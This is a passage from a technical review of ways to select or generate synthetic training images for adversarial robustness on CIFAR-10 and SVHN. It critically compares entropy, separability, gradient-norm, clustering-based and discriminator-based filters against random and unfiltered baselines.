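Selecting high-entropy images from a finished pool is risky, because images the labeller is unsure about are more likely to be mislabelled. If the labeller is calibrated, an image with probabilities (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) has a 40% chance of having the wrong pseudo-label. A filter that prefers such images keeps mislabelled and malformed images along with informative ones. The risk is smaller if the generator supplies the label, because the label then doesn't depend directly on a classifier's prediction, although the generator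 may still have produced the wrong kind of object.

Another approach is to generate uncertain images instead of searching for them. In 2025 Askari-Hemmat and colleagues developed such a method under the name deliberate practice. It steers a diffusion model during sampling towards images on which the current classifier has high entropy, and generates new ones as training proceeds. If $p(x\mid y)$ is the generator's distribution for class $y$, the steering approximates sampling from

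$$p_\omega(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(x\mid y)\,e^{\omega H(x)},\qquad \omega>0 .$$

A larger $\omega$ produces images the classifier is less certain about, while a negative $\omega$ would favour images it is more certain about, as a low-entropy filter does with a hard cutoff. Because the factor $p(x\mid y)$ remains, the method favours images that are both plausible for their class and difficult for the classifier, whereas a filter that ranks by entropy alone doesn't account for plausibility. The method's selection also changes as the classifier improves, while a one-off filter uses scores from a fixed network.

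Askari-Hemmat and colleagues studied ordinary training, so their results are not evidence that high-entropy images improve robust accuracy. The type of training matters because Dong and colleagues found that the harder half of CIFAR-10 was better for ordinary training and the easier half was better for adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues found that adding more EDM images lowered accuracy on the training set and raised it on the test set. They conclude that some of the generated images are hard to classify robustly and that these images improve robustness. But the same pattern would appear if all the images were equally hard. With training length fixed, a larger set means fewer repetitions of each image, so the network memorises less and scores lower on its training data. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that holds the number of images constant and varies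 only their entropy.

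## The experiment that compared the filters

Ouyang and colleagues tested all four filters on CIFAR-10, with the number of generated images fixed at 50,000, 200,000 or one million. Their separability filter gave lower robust accuracy than no selection at every size, and at 50,000 images it cancelled all the benefit of the generated data. The other three filters appear to help in some cases, but the gains at one million images are small enough to be due to chance. The larger gains at 50,000 images either disappeared between the two versions of the paper or lack a dependable baseline.

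### How the comparison worked

Every classifier was a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on the 50,000 real training images and the generated ones. Training used a ten-step attack and ran for 400 epochs in batches of 1,024 images. The generated images came from two samplers: DDIM, which produced each image in 200 denoising steps, and Contrastive-DP, which added a term to each DDIM step that pushes the images in a batch apart in embedding space. LaNet supplied the pseudo-labels and entropy scores for both sets of images, so each image's label always matched the prediction used to compute its score.

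In this comparison, a network's robust accuracy is the lower of its AutoAttack and AA+MT scores. The 2022 version of the paper uses this measure throughout. The 2023 version keeps it for the filter comparison but reports its main results with AutoAttack alone. Therefore, only the 2022 version gives unfiltered DDIM results on the same measure as the filter results.

Training on real images alone gave 49.54% robust and 81.09% clean accuracy. Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy and then clean accuracy, in per cent, with generated images added. Where the two versions of the paper disagree, the table gives the figures from both.

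| Sampler and filter | 50,000 images | 200,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, no filter | 52.46 / 84.65 | 54.99 / 85.86 | 56.61 / 85.37 |
| DDIM, separability | 49.49 / 79.93 | 54.90 / 85.09 | 56.08 / 84.87 |
| Contrastive-DP, main result | 53.91 / 83.66 | 55.79 / 85.71 | 56.84 / 86.30 |
| Contrastive-DP, gradient norm | 2022: 55.09 / 83.92; 2023: 49.47 / 80.41 | 55.17 / 84.64 | 57.11 / 86.36 |
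| Contrastive-DP, robust gradient norm | 55.23 / 83.91 | 55.42 / 84.78 | 57.18 / 85.93 |
| Contrastive-DP, entropy | 2022: 55.08 / 84.17; 2023: 53.91 / 83.66 | 55.79 / 85.71 | 56.84 / 86.30 |

The next table gives the change in robust accuracy, in points, relative to the result without a named filter from the same sampler.

| Filter | 50,000 images | 200,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
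| Separability (DDIM) | −2.97 | −0.09 | −0.53 |
| Gradient norm (Contrastive-DP) | +1.18 or −4.44 | −0.62 | +0.27 |
| Robust gradient norm (Contrastive-DP) | +1.32 | −0.37 | +0.34 |
| Entropy (Contrastive-DP) | +1.17 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each filter. If each entry comes from a single run and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the results of two identical set-ups would differ by more than 0.7 points about one time in twenty. By that standard, chance is unlikely to explain any of the non-zero changes at 50,000 images, but it could explain all the changes at the larger sizes. Sources of error other than chance could also affect the results.

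### Separability did worse than no selection

Only the two DDIM rows compare a filtered set with a clearly unfiltered set of the same size from the same sampler. Adding 50,000 unfiltered images raised robust accuracy by 2.92 points over real images alone, while adding 50,000 filtered images lowered it by 0.05 points. The filtered images also lowered clean accuracy by 1.16 points relative to real images alone, leaving it 4.72 points below the unfiltered result.

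At 200,000 images, the filter made almost no difference to robust accuracy, and the loss of 0.53 points at one million could be due to chance. Clean accuracy also fell, by 0.77 points at 200,000 images and 0.50 points at one million.

The loss may have been much larger at 50,000 images because the selection was stricter. With equal classes, the filter kept 5,000 images per class for the smallest set and 100,000 for the largest. If Ouyang and colleagues drew all three sets from one pool, the smallest contained only the images with the most extreme filter scores. How extreme depends on the size of the pool, which they don't report. From a pool of five million, the filter would have kept 1%, 4% and 20% of the images for the three sets. From a pool of 1.2 million, it would have kept about 4%, 17% and 83%, and keeping 83% of the pool can hardly change the training data.

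The result at 50,000 images is also weak evidence about which separability rule the experiment used. The ambiguous images that the printed all-centroid rule selects could plausibly lower clean accuracy below the level for real images alone. The typical images that the own-centroid rule selects might add little, but it is harder to see why they would lower accuracy. However, generated images take up part of each training batch, so repetitive ones could still reduce accuracy by displacing real images.

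This result counts against this filter, at least for small sets. It doesn't refute the theory that better-separated classes help, because discarding images is not the same as moving classes apart.

### The entropy results repeat the main results

In the 2023 version, the results for the entropy filter equal the main Contrastive-DP results from 2022 at every size, in both clean and robust accuracy. In the 2022 version, the two sets of results already matched at 200,000 and one million images. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, two separate training runs with the same expected accuracy would agree to the hundredth of a point about once in 70 cases, and four independent agreements would occur about once in 25 million. The entropy results and the main results therefore almost certainly come from the same networks.

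One explanation is that the main Contrastive-DP images were unfiltered and the entropy row repeats their results. The other is that Ouyang and colleagues applied the entropy filter to all their Contrastive-DP images, including those used for the main results.

The description of the method favours the explanation that the main images were unfiltered. The appendix of the 2022 version goes from generation to labelling to adversarial training without mentioning a filter, which would be an odd omission if every main result depended on one. Ouyang and colleagues also write that they study how to generate informative samples instead of selecting them from the output of an ordinary diffusion model.

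Some evidence, however, suggests that the standard images were the entropy-filtered ones. The later version of the paper changes the entropy filter's result at 50,000 images from 55.08% to 53.91%, which makes the whole row agree with the main results. An author would make that change on realising that the two sets of images were the same. Entropy selection would also have been easy to include by default, because LaNet already computes the necessary probabilities when it labels the images. The question remains open without the filters' code.

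If the main images were unfiltered, the experiment has no result for the entropy filter at 200,000 or one million images, and the gradient-norm filters have a proper baseline. If the main images were filtered by entropy, the experiment has no unfiltered Contrastive-DP result. The gradient-norm rows in the table would then show how those filters compare with an entropy filter, and the gap between Contrastive-DP and DDIM would reflect both the sampler and the filter.

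The table does not show in either case that selecting by entropy helps. The only separate result for entropy selection is the 55.08% in the 2022 version, which the 2023 version omits.

### The results at 50,000 images changed

The gradient-norm filter has the largest discrepancy. With 50,000 images, it reached 55.09% robust accuracy in the 2022 version and 49.47% in the 2023 version. Its clean accuracy fell from 83.92% to 80.41%. All its other entries stayed the same, and Ouyang and colleagues give no reason for the change. The filter's robust accuracy is therefore either 1.18 points above the main result or 4.44 points below it. The lower figure would put it just below training on real images alone.

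The lower figure fits better with how the filter works. The filter gives top rank to images for which its scoring network confidently predicts a different label from LaNet's. Suppose the pool had five million images and 2% of them, or 100,000, were of this kind, spread evenly over the classes. They would make up all of a set of 50,000, half of a set of 200,000 and a tenth of a set of one million. The filter should therefore do the most harm to the smallest set and progressively less to larger ones. The changes in the 2023 version (−4.44, −0.62 and +0.27 points) follow that order, but those in the 2022 version (+1.18, −0.62 and +0.27) do not.

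The 2022 figures are also doubtful because three different filters gave nearly the same improvement. With 50,000 images, the gradient-norm, robust gradient-norm and entropy filters reached 55.09%, 55.23% and 55.08%, all more than a point above the main result. The gradient-norm and entropy filters should select very different images, so it would be surprising if both helped by the same amount. The three filtered runs more likely shared some other difference from the main run, such as a change in the training settings.

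The robust gradient norm's result of 55.23% is the same in both versions. Taken alone, its gain of 1.32 points at 50,000 images is the experiment's best evidence that any filter helps. An unrelated difference may have raised all three results in 2022, in which case the 2023 version probably corrected only the other two. The gain could also be real, since the robust score should select fewer wrong labels than the ordinary one, but the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

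Knowing which network scored the images would help to explain the results. Ouyang and colleagues computed the embeddings for Contrastive-DP with a pre-trained WRN-28-10 that they attribute to Gowal and colleagues, probably one of the adversarially trained networks. If they also used it to score the images, many of those that the ordinary gradient norm selected would be hard but correctly labelled. The 49.47% result would then be further evidence that hard images harm adversarial training even when their labels are right, as Dong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found for real photographs.

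### Small differences at the larger sizes

With 200,000 images, the two gradient-norm filters scored 0.62 and 0.37 points lower in robust accuracy than the main Contrastive-DP result, and about one point lower in clean accuracy. With a million images, they scored 0.27 and 0.34 points higher in robust accuracy.

The drops in robust accuracy at 200,000 images may partly reflect an unusually good main result. Ouyang and colleagues also trained on Contrastive-DP images made with half and with double the usual strength of the contrastive term. At 200,000 images, robust accuracy was 55.24% and 55.33%, compared with 55.79% at the usual strength. The gradient-norm filters gave about the same results as the other two strengths, 55.17% and 55.42%. So the filters may have made no difference, and the main run may have been lucky. The usual strength could also be the best one, in which case the filters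 did lower robust accuracy.

At a million images, changing the strength only moved results between 56.69% and 56.84%. Both gradient-norm filters are above that range, which is mildly encouraging, but they use related scores and may have selected many of the same images, so their results are not independent evidence. With the spread assumed above, a difference of about 0.3 points would not be statistically significant at the 5% level even if each figure were an average of three runs.

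With a million images, batch size may have affected robust accuracy more than the filters did. In a separate comparison of contrastive losses, Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 256 images instead of 1,024. With the same type of contrastive loss as in the main experiment, robust accuracy was 55.95% or 56.12%, depending on whether they added a small network to compute the embeddings. Both are at least 0.7 points below the main result of 56.84%. If the batch size caused this, it had more than twice the effect of either gradient-norm filter. A difference of 0.3 points is therefore only meaningful if every other setting was identical, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to check.

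The effects were small at a million images, perhaps because the choice of images matters little when there are so many, or perhaps because the pool was so close to a million that the filters discarded few images. In the second case, a much larger pool could produce a larger gain or a larger loss.

### Comparing filters across two samplers

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that every selection method applied to Contrastive-DP images beats selection applied to DDIM images, and that guiding the sampler is therefore better than filtering its output. The first claim held for robust accuracy in the 2022 version. In the 2023 version it fails at 50,000 images, where the gradient-norm filter on Contrastive-DP scored 49.47% and the separability filter on DDIM scored 49.49%. These scores differ by two test images, so they are effectively equal. The claim also fails for clean accuracy at 200,000 images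 in both versions, where the gradient-norm filters on Contrastive-DP reached 84.64% and 84.78%, compared with 85.09% for filtered DDIM.

The design of the comparison matters more than these exceptions. DDIM images were filtered only by separability, and Contrastive-DP images were never filtered that way, so a difference between the two groups could come from the sampler, the filter or both. Filtering by separability also made the DDIM images less useful, so filtered DDIM is a weaker baseline than unfiltered DDIM. With a million images, Contrastive-DP filtered by robust gradient norm is 1.10 points ahead of filtered DDIM but only 0.57 points ahead of unfiltered DDIM.

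Showing that guidance is better than selection would have required applying the other filters to DDIM as well. If a robust gradient-norm filter raised DDIM from 56.61% to about 57%, for example, it would match or exceed the main Contrastive-DP result of 56.84%. There is no evidence that it would, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

### Doubts about the scores themselves

The classifiers in this experiment were less robust than similar ones elsewhere. Trained on real images alone, Ouyang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 scored 49.54%, whereas Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10s averaged 54.44% under AA+MT. With a million unfiltered diffusion images, the scores were 56.61% and 60.73%, although the two groups used different samplers. Ouyang and colleagues used unofficial training code, which may explain some of the gap. Any filter that helped in this experiment might not help in a stronger training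 set-up.

The main results also rose sharply between the two versions, when Ouyang and colleagues switched to AutoAttack alone and reported averages of three runs. Contrastive-DP's robust accuracy with a million images went from 56.84% to 59.99%. Its clean accuracy stayed the same to the hundredth of a point at all three sizes, which suggests that they tested the same networks again. The change of attack shouldn't make such a difference, because Gowal and colleagues found almost no gap between AutoAttack and AA+MT on CIFAR-10. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the rise.

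Whatever lowered the 2022 scores apparently did not lower them all by the same amount, so comparisons within the filter table may not hold. With 50,000 images, the DDIM score rose by 3.83 points between the versions and the Contrastive-DP score rose by 2.69. The 1.14-point difference is nearly as large as the robust gradient norm's gain of 1.32 with the same number of images. Only the 2.97-point loss from separability and the 2023 figure for the gradient norm are clearly larger than this difference.

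Because of the switch, the main results and the filter table in the 2023 version use different measures and can't be compared directly. The main results give unfiltered DDIM 59.85% with a million images, and the filter table gives the robust gradient norm 57.18%, but this gap of almost 3 points doesn't show that the filter lowers robustness. On the older measure, which the filter table uses, unfiltered DDIM scored 56.61%.

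### The missing runs

Two samplers, each used with no filter or one of four filters, make ten combinations. The experiment covers at most five: DDIM with no filter and with separability, Contrastive-DP with each of the two gradient norms, and one set of Contrastive-DP results that is either unfiltered or filtered by entropy. A repeat would need to add the other five, along with a random sample from the same pool as the baseline for each sampler. With seven runs per combination, about the number needed to detect a gain of 0.3 points, it would train 70 networks for the million-image sets alone.

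The pool size matters as much as the number of runs because it determines how strict each filter is. Selecting 50,000 images from pools of different sizes would show whether strict selection causes the losses at that set size. Checking the labels by hand in a small sample of each selected set would show whether the gradient-norm filter does harm by selecting mislabelled images or correctly labelled hard ones.

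Ouyang and colleagues tested the filters only with TRADES on CIFAR-10, so the filters might also behave differently under another training loss or on other images. They repeated their comparison of samplers with the plain min-max loss, and tested Contrastive-DP on handwritten digits and traffic signs, but did not include the filters in those tests. Wrong labels matter more under the min-max loss, so a filter that favors mislabeled images would probably do more harm there, and one that removes them could help more.

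## Selecting by distance to the decision boundary or to the real data

Two other selection criteria were compared with random selection of the same number of images, a control that the experiment of Ouyang and colleagues mostly lacked. The first favours images near the boundary between two classes, which are hard to classify. With generated images, it raised robust accuracy by 1.3 to 3.2 points over random selection but didn't clearly beat training on the whole pool. The second favours images that are hard to tell from real ones, whether or not they are easy to classify. It gained 0.1 to 0.7 points over random selection.

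### Finding boundary images with k-means

In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) aim to match the robustness achieved by training on a large pool while using only a small part of it. For CIFAR-10, they first train an ordinary WRN-28-10 on the real images. This network assigns the pseudo-labels and computes an embedding $z$ for every image in the pool.

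Next, k-means clustering divides the embeddings into $k$ groups. The algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest of $k$ centroids, moves each centroid to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. It doesn't use the labels, but a trained classifier places images of the same class close together, so with ten clusters each group should correspond roughly to one class. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are an image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest centroids, its score is

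$$\Delta d = d_2-d_1 .$$

A typical member of a class is much closer to one centroid than to any other. An image that could belong to either of two classes is about equally far from both centroids, so its $\Delta d$ is near zero. The LCS-KM filter selects the images with the smallest $\Delta d$. It ranks the whole pool together rather than each class separately, so similar classes such as cats and dogs may be overrepresented in the selection.

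The score only approximates distance from the boundary. If $D$ is the distance between the two centroids and $t$ is the image's distance from the plane halfway between them, then

$$\Delta d=\frac{2Dt}{d_1+d_2}.$$

Because of the denominator, the filter favours images far from both centroids. Suppose the centroids are 2 units apart. An image on the line between them, 0.1 units from the midpoint, scores 0.20. An image 0.5 units from the halfway plane but 6 units away from the line resembles neither class, yet it scores 0.16 and the filter ranks it first. The filter could therefore mistake malformed images for boundary images.

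Ghosh and colleagues tested two other ways of finding boundary images. One selects the images with the lowest classifier confidence. The other, LCS-GMM, fits a mixture of normal distributions to the embeddings and selects images whose two most probable components are almost equally likely.

### Why part of the selection is random

All three methods take only a share $\beta$ of their images from the boundary and draw the rest at random from the remaining pool. With $\beta=0.4$, a selection of 200,000 images from a million contains the 80,000 with the smallest $\Delta d$ and 120,000 random others. Ghosh and colleagues do this because a network trained on too many boundary images can overfit to them and do worse on the rest. The random images also keep some coverage of the whole distribution.

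The best share of boundary images was 0.4 when selecting 200,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, and 0.6 when selecting a tenth of the extra real images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. In general, smaller selections did better with a larger share of boundary images.

### Results against random subsets

Each dataset had a generated pool of one million DDPM images. Ghosh and colleagues trained with TRADES, using a WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and the smaller WRN-16-8 for SVHN. The perturbation limit was about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and half that for SVHN. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

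| Generated images used | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, LCS-KM | SVHN, random | SVHN, LCS-KM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49.6% | 52.5% | 70.5% | 72.6% |
| 100,000 | 52.6% | 55.8% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| 200,000 | 54.2% | 57.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy was 49.2% on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on SVHN. With the whole pool it was 58.4% and 75.2%.

The selected sets outperformed random subsets of the same size in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 the lead was about three points at each size, far more than the usual difference between repeated runs, although the results include no measure of spread. Tuning $\beta$ gave the selected sets a slight advantage, since random subsets have no such setting, but this is unlikely to explain three points. The code is public.

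Choosing low-confidence images, with the rest again picked at random, also beat random selection on generated CIFAR-10 images, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The standard recipes do nearly the opposite and keep the images with the highest confidence. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test a high-confidence filter, so their results don't show how it compares with random selection.

The same method worked on real unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10 the pool was the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues had selected, and for SVHN it was 531,000 further photographs of digits. LCS-KM beat random subsets by 2.9 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.9 to 2.6 on SVHN. With a ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-10 web images, its lead was smaller, at 0.9 to 1.6 points under a PGD attack.

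Ghosh and colleagues also used only real images, training on labelled chest X-rays from one collection and unlabelled ones from another. With a tenth of the unlabelled images, selection gave 56% robust accuracy, compared with 53% for random choice. The test set is a fifth of the 852 labelled images, so the difference is about five images.

### Matching the full set is not beating it

On generated CIFAR-10 images, training on the best selection scored 1.2 points lower than training on the whole pool (57.2% against 58.4%). A better learning-rate schedule raised the whole-pool result to 59.9%, which widens the gap to 2.7 points. On SVHN, training on 200,000 selected images scored 0.1 points higher under AutoAttack than training on the full million, which is a tie. The lead was larger under PGD, at 87.2% against 86.3%.

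The benefit is less computing time. The CIFAR-10 experiment took 19.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor with 200,000 selected images and 61.0 hours with the whole pool, including generation and selection. Both figures exclude the 55 minutes spent training the labeller, which both methods need.

The time saved comes from training for fewer epochs. An epoch processes 50,000 images regardless of pool size, so selecting fewer images doesn't make it faster. Ghosh and colleagues stopped training after 100 epochs with the selected images, when robust accuracy peaked, and after 400 with the whole pool. Training on the whole pool could also stop after 100 epochs, which would take about 18 hours in total.

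In the CIFAR-10 control, the network trained on all the generated images had 55.9% robust accuracy after 100 epochs, 1.3 points less than the one trained on selected images. With the real web images, the difference was only 0.2 points (57.6% against 57.8%). Selection therefore seems to help when training is too short to use the whole pool, at least with generated images. When training was long enough to use the whole pool, doing so gave better results on CIFAR-10 than selection.

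### Generating boundary images directly

A filter needs the whole pool before it can select anything. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this with a second method, LCG-KM. Unlike Contrastive-DP, which steers each image during sampling, LCG-KM changes the diffusion model's weights beforehand so that the model produces boundary images more often.

The method runs k-means on the embeddings of the real training images, since no generated pool exists yet. It then adds noise to real images, lets the diffusion model remove one step of it, and computes $\Delta d$ for the result. Fine-tuning minimises

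$$L_{\mathrm{DDPM}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta d(\hat x)\big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{DDPM}}$ is the model's usual training loss and $\hat x$ is the partly denoised image. The second term pushes images towards the halfway plane between two clusters. The first keeps them realistic, because a meaningless image can also have a small $\Delta d$. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and 10 to 20 epochs of fine-tuning usually worked best. Longer fine-tuning made the images less recognisable and less varied. The fine-tuned model supplies only the share $\beta$ of the final set, and the original model generates the rest.

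With 200,000 images, LCG-KM reached 57.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as selection (57.2%). The random subset in the table above, which scored 54.2%, is a suitable control because it also has 200,000 images, drawn from the unmodified generator. LCG-KM took 15.7 hours in total, against 19.1 for selection. Most of the difference is generation time, which was 46 minutes for 200,000 images and 3.9 hours for a million. The saving would be larger for pools of many millions.

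### Why hard images helped here

These results seem to conflict with studies of real photographs, in which removing hard images made classifiers more robust. The EasyCore method of Ramesh and colleagues selects almost the opposite kind of image, keeping the easy ones. In their plot of embeddings, the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images formed the centres of the class clusters, while the 10,000 hardest lay at the edges and mixed with other classes. They argue that training on the hard images bends the decision boundary more sharply, which makes it easier for an attack to push nearby images across it.

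The argument for boundary images also relies on a weak precedent. Ghosh and colleagues draw on GAIRAT, a training method whose advantage under PGD became a large deficit when Dong and colleagues retested it with AutoAttack. On generated CIFAR-10 images, however, Ghosh and colleagues' own lead over random selection was at least as large under AutoAttack as under PGD.

The share of randomly chosen images probably explains part of the conflict. In the CIFAR-10 selection of 200,000, three fifths of the generated images were chosen at random, and all the real images remained in training. In the experiments where hard images did the most harm, the network was trained almost entirely on hard images.

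The pools may also have started with too few ambiguous images. Yamaguchi and Fukuda found that diffusion images cluster near the centre of the real distribution, and Carmon and colleagues had selected the web images for high classifier scores. Adding images near the decision boundary would make up some of the shortage in either pool, whereas the original CIFAR-10 training set already contains its natural share of them.

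Wrong labels don't seem to have limited the gain on SVHN, where the extra photographs have known labels. With a tenth of the images, accuracy under PGD stayed at 86.3% for LCS-KM and rose from 82.0% to 82.7% for random selection when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the pseudo-labels with the known labels. The evidence is weaker for CIFAR-10, where the labeller was right on only 90.5% of test images. Many of its errors must lie near the boundary, so a more accurate labeller might increase the benefit of selection.

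### How closeness to the real data limits the loss of robustness

Sehwag and colleagues start from a different question: how much robustness can a classifier lose when it moves from generated images to real ones? They define the average robustness of a classifier $h$ on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the expected distance from an image to the nearest one that $h$ gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big].$$

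To compare the generated distribution $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ with the real one, they use the conditional Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing every real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The conditional Wasserstein distance, $\mathrm{cwd}$, is this smallest average, taken over all classes. If the classes are equally frequent in both distributions, every classifier satisfies

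$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. A real image's distance to the nearest misclassified image is at most its distance to its generated partner plus the partner's distance to its own nearest misclassified image. Averaging over all pairs gives one direction of the bound, and swapping the real and generated images gives the other. For example, if generated images are on average 0.5 units from the nearest misclassified image and $\mathrm{cwd}$ is 0.1, real images are on average at least 0.4 units away.

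Generated images are paired only with real images that have the same label, so wrong labels increase the distance. For example, a generated dog labeled "cat" must be paired with a real cat. The bound therefore depends on both image quality and label accuracy.

The bound has two practical limits. First, it concerns average robustness, which a few images very far from any error can raise without changing robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under an attack of a fixed size. Second, the conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples of photographs. Sehwag and colleagues checked the bound on ten artificial classes with normal distributions in 128 dimensions, using a related distance that has an exact formula.

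### A discriminator under attack

Sehwag and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that separates real images from generated ones, as a substitute that works for photographs. An ordinary discriminator is of little use, because a ResNet-18 identified the output of all seven generators they tested, including DDPM, almost without error. They therefore let an attacker change each image by up to $\epsilon$. If the real and generated images are close together, a small change makes them indistinguishable, and the discriminator's accuracy falls quickly to the 50% expected from guessing as $\epsilon$ increases.

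Their measure, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. With $\mathrm{Racc}^*_\epsilon$ for the accuracy of the best possible discriminator under attacks of size $\epsilon$,

$$\mathrm{ARC}(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}})=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\epsilon(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}})-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon .$$

Suppose the real images lie on a sphere and the generated ones on a slightly larger sphere around it, with a gap of 0.4. An attacker who can move images from both sets by 0.2 can make them meet in the middle. The discriminator is always right when the attacker's limit is below 0.2 and can only guess when it is above, so ARC is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, a quarter of the gap.

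Sehwag and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{cwd}\ge4\,\mathrm{ARC}$ in general, so a large ARC implies that the distributions are far apart, but a small one doesn't imply that they are close. One reason is that the discriminator isn't given the class labels, so it can't detect a realistic image with the wrong label. Together, the two theorems therefore don't guarantee that training on images from a generator with a low ARC will produce a robust classifier.

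Sehwag and colleagues tested ARC on seven generators. For each one, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on a million of the generator's CIFAR-10 images and measured its robust accuracy on real images. ARC ranked the generators in the same order as robust accuracy did, from DDPM (ARC 0.06, robust accuracy 53.1%) to DiffBigGAN (1.55 and 32.4%). FID ranked StyleGAN first, although training on its images gave a robust accuracy of only 45.0%.

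### Selecting single images by discriminator score

The same kind of discriminator can score individual images. With $\sigma(x)$ for its output, the synthetic score is

$$s(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sigma(x+\delta),$$

and the filter keeps the images with the lowest scores. For a low score to mean closeness to the real data, $\sigma$ has to be the probability that an image is generated. The definition of discriminator accuracy in the same paper uses the opposite convention, with 1 for real images. The name of the score and the results fit the first reading. Sehwag and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to only 0.25/255 for this discriminator.

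They first tested whether the score was informative. They sorted six million DDPM images by score, divided them into ten groups of 600,000, and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real CIFAR-10 images. The groups with the lowest scores gave the highest robust accuracy, up to 4 points above the group with the highest scores.

The test of the filter itself compared the ten million lowest-scoring images from a pool of 15 million with ten million random ones. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In the first two rows, the attack has the usual limit on how much it can change each value in the image, and in the last two, the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change.

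| Attack limit and network | Random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 55.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, WRN-34-10 | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| $\ell_2$, ResNet-18 | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| $\ell_2$, WRN-34-10 | 77.1% | 77.8% |

All four differences favour the filter, but chance could explain the two smaller ones, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs. If all the networks used the same two sets of images, the four results are also not fully independent. The pool combined six million images from an earlier project with nine million that Sehwag and colleagues generated with a newer sampling technique. If the selected and random sets contained different shares of these two groups, part of the gain could come from the sampling technique.

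The filter was also mild, keeping two thirds of the pool. If robust accuracy falls steadily by 4 points from the best group to the worst, the best two thirds should average only about 0.7 points more than the whole pool. The group results suggest a stricter selection could gain more, but it would leave fewer images. Sehwag and colleagues don't compare the selected ten million images with all 15 million, so the experiment shows at most that filtered images are better than the same number of unfiltered ones.

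### Whether one image can meet both criteria

LCS-KM measures an image's position between classes, while the discriminator measures its resemblance to real data of any class. The two criteria can therefore agree or disagree about the same image.

| Generated image | Near a class boundary | Hard to tell from a real image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear picture of a dog | No | Yes |
| Realistic but distant animal, either a cat or a dog | Yes | Yes |
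| Recognisable dog with visible generation errors | No | No |
| Shapeless patch of fur | Yes | No |

The second image meets both criteria, and CIFAR-10 contains real pictures like it. Combining the criteria could help with images like the last one, which a boundary filter may keep because it resembles two classes equally, but which a good discriminator should reject. One could first discard the images with high synthetic scores and then apply LCS-KM to the rest. Neither group tested this combination.

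The criteria may overlap more than the table suggests. A discriminator learns which kinds of image the generator produces too often. Suppose a generator produces images of typical dogs twice as often as they occur in the real data, and images of unusual dogs half as often. With equal numbers of real and generated images in training, and ignoring the attack, the best discriminator gives the typical dogs a 67% probability of being generated and the unusual ones 33%. A filter that keeps images with low probabilities would then prefer unusual images, some of which lie near a class boundary. This holds only if the discriminator responds to what the images show, and not just to faint traces left by the generator.

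### Other recent scores

In ordinary training, a filtered set of generated images has outperformed the full pool. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, pruned a million synthetic images made for CIFAR-100 and compared the results with random pruning and with training on every image. They used two scores that track a network's predictions during training: one measures how much the probability of the correct class varies between epochs, and the other approximates each image's effect through its gradients. Pruning with either score gave higher clean accuracy than training on the whole set, which they attribute to the removal of noisy images.

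They also found a way to score a large pool with less computation. The method computes scores for a random part of the pool, usually 20%, and estimates the others from images with similar embeddings. Selecting images by estimated scores also improved on training with the full synthetic set, though by less than selecting by computed scores. The method could make compute-heavy scores such as the robust gradient norm practical for millions of images. But the gain in clean accuracy may not carry over to robust accuracy.

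*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) ranks images by how much a network's output changes relative to the size of a sampled change in the input. Like the method of Ye and colleagues, it chooses which images in each training batch to attack and keeps the others unaltered. If used to filter a pool of generated images, this kind of score would find those with unstable predictions without a full attack on each one.

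## Filtering compared with better or more generated images

Filtering uses computation to generate images that never enter training. The same computation could be used to steer the generator towards more useful images, to obtain a better generator, or to train for longer on a larger set. On CIFAR-10, steering added about 0.3 points of robust accuracy on average. A better generator added about three points with the same number of images, and larger sets combined with longer training added several more. In published results that allow a comparison at almost equal computation, training on all five million images in a pool beat training on the most confidently classified fifth.

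### Steering the generator

Contrastive-DP, the sampler of Ouyang and colleagues, modifies the ordinary DDIM denoising step. At each step a diffusion model has a partly denoised image $x_t$, and its network estimates the noise still in it, $\hat e_\theta(x_t,t)$. Write $e_t$ for the estimate that the sampler uses and $a_t$ for a fixed schedule that rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The DDIM step is then

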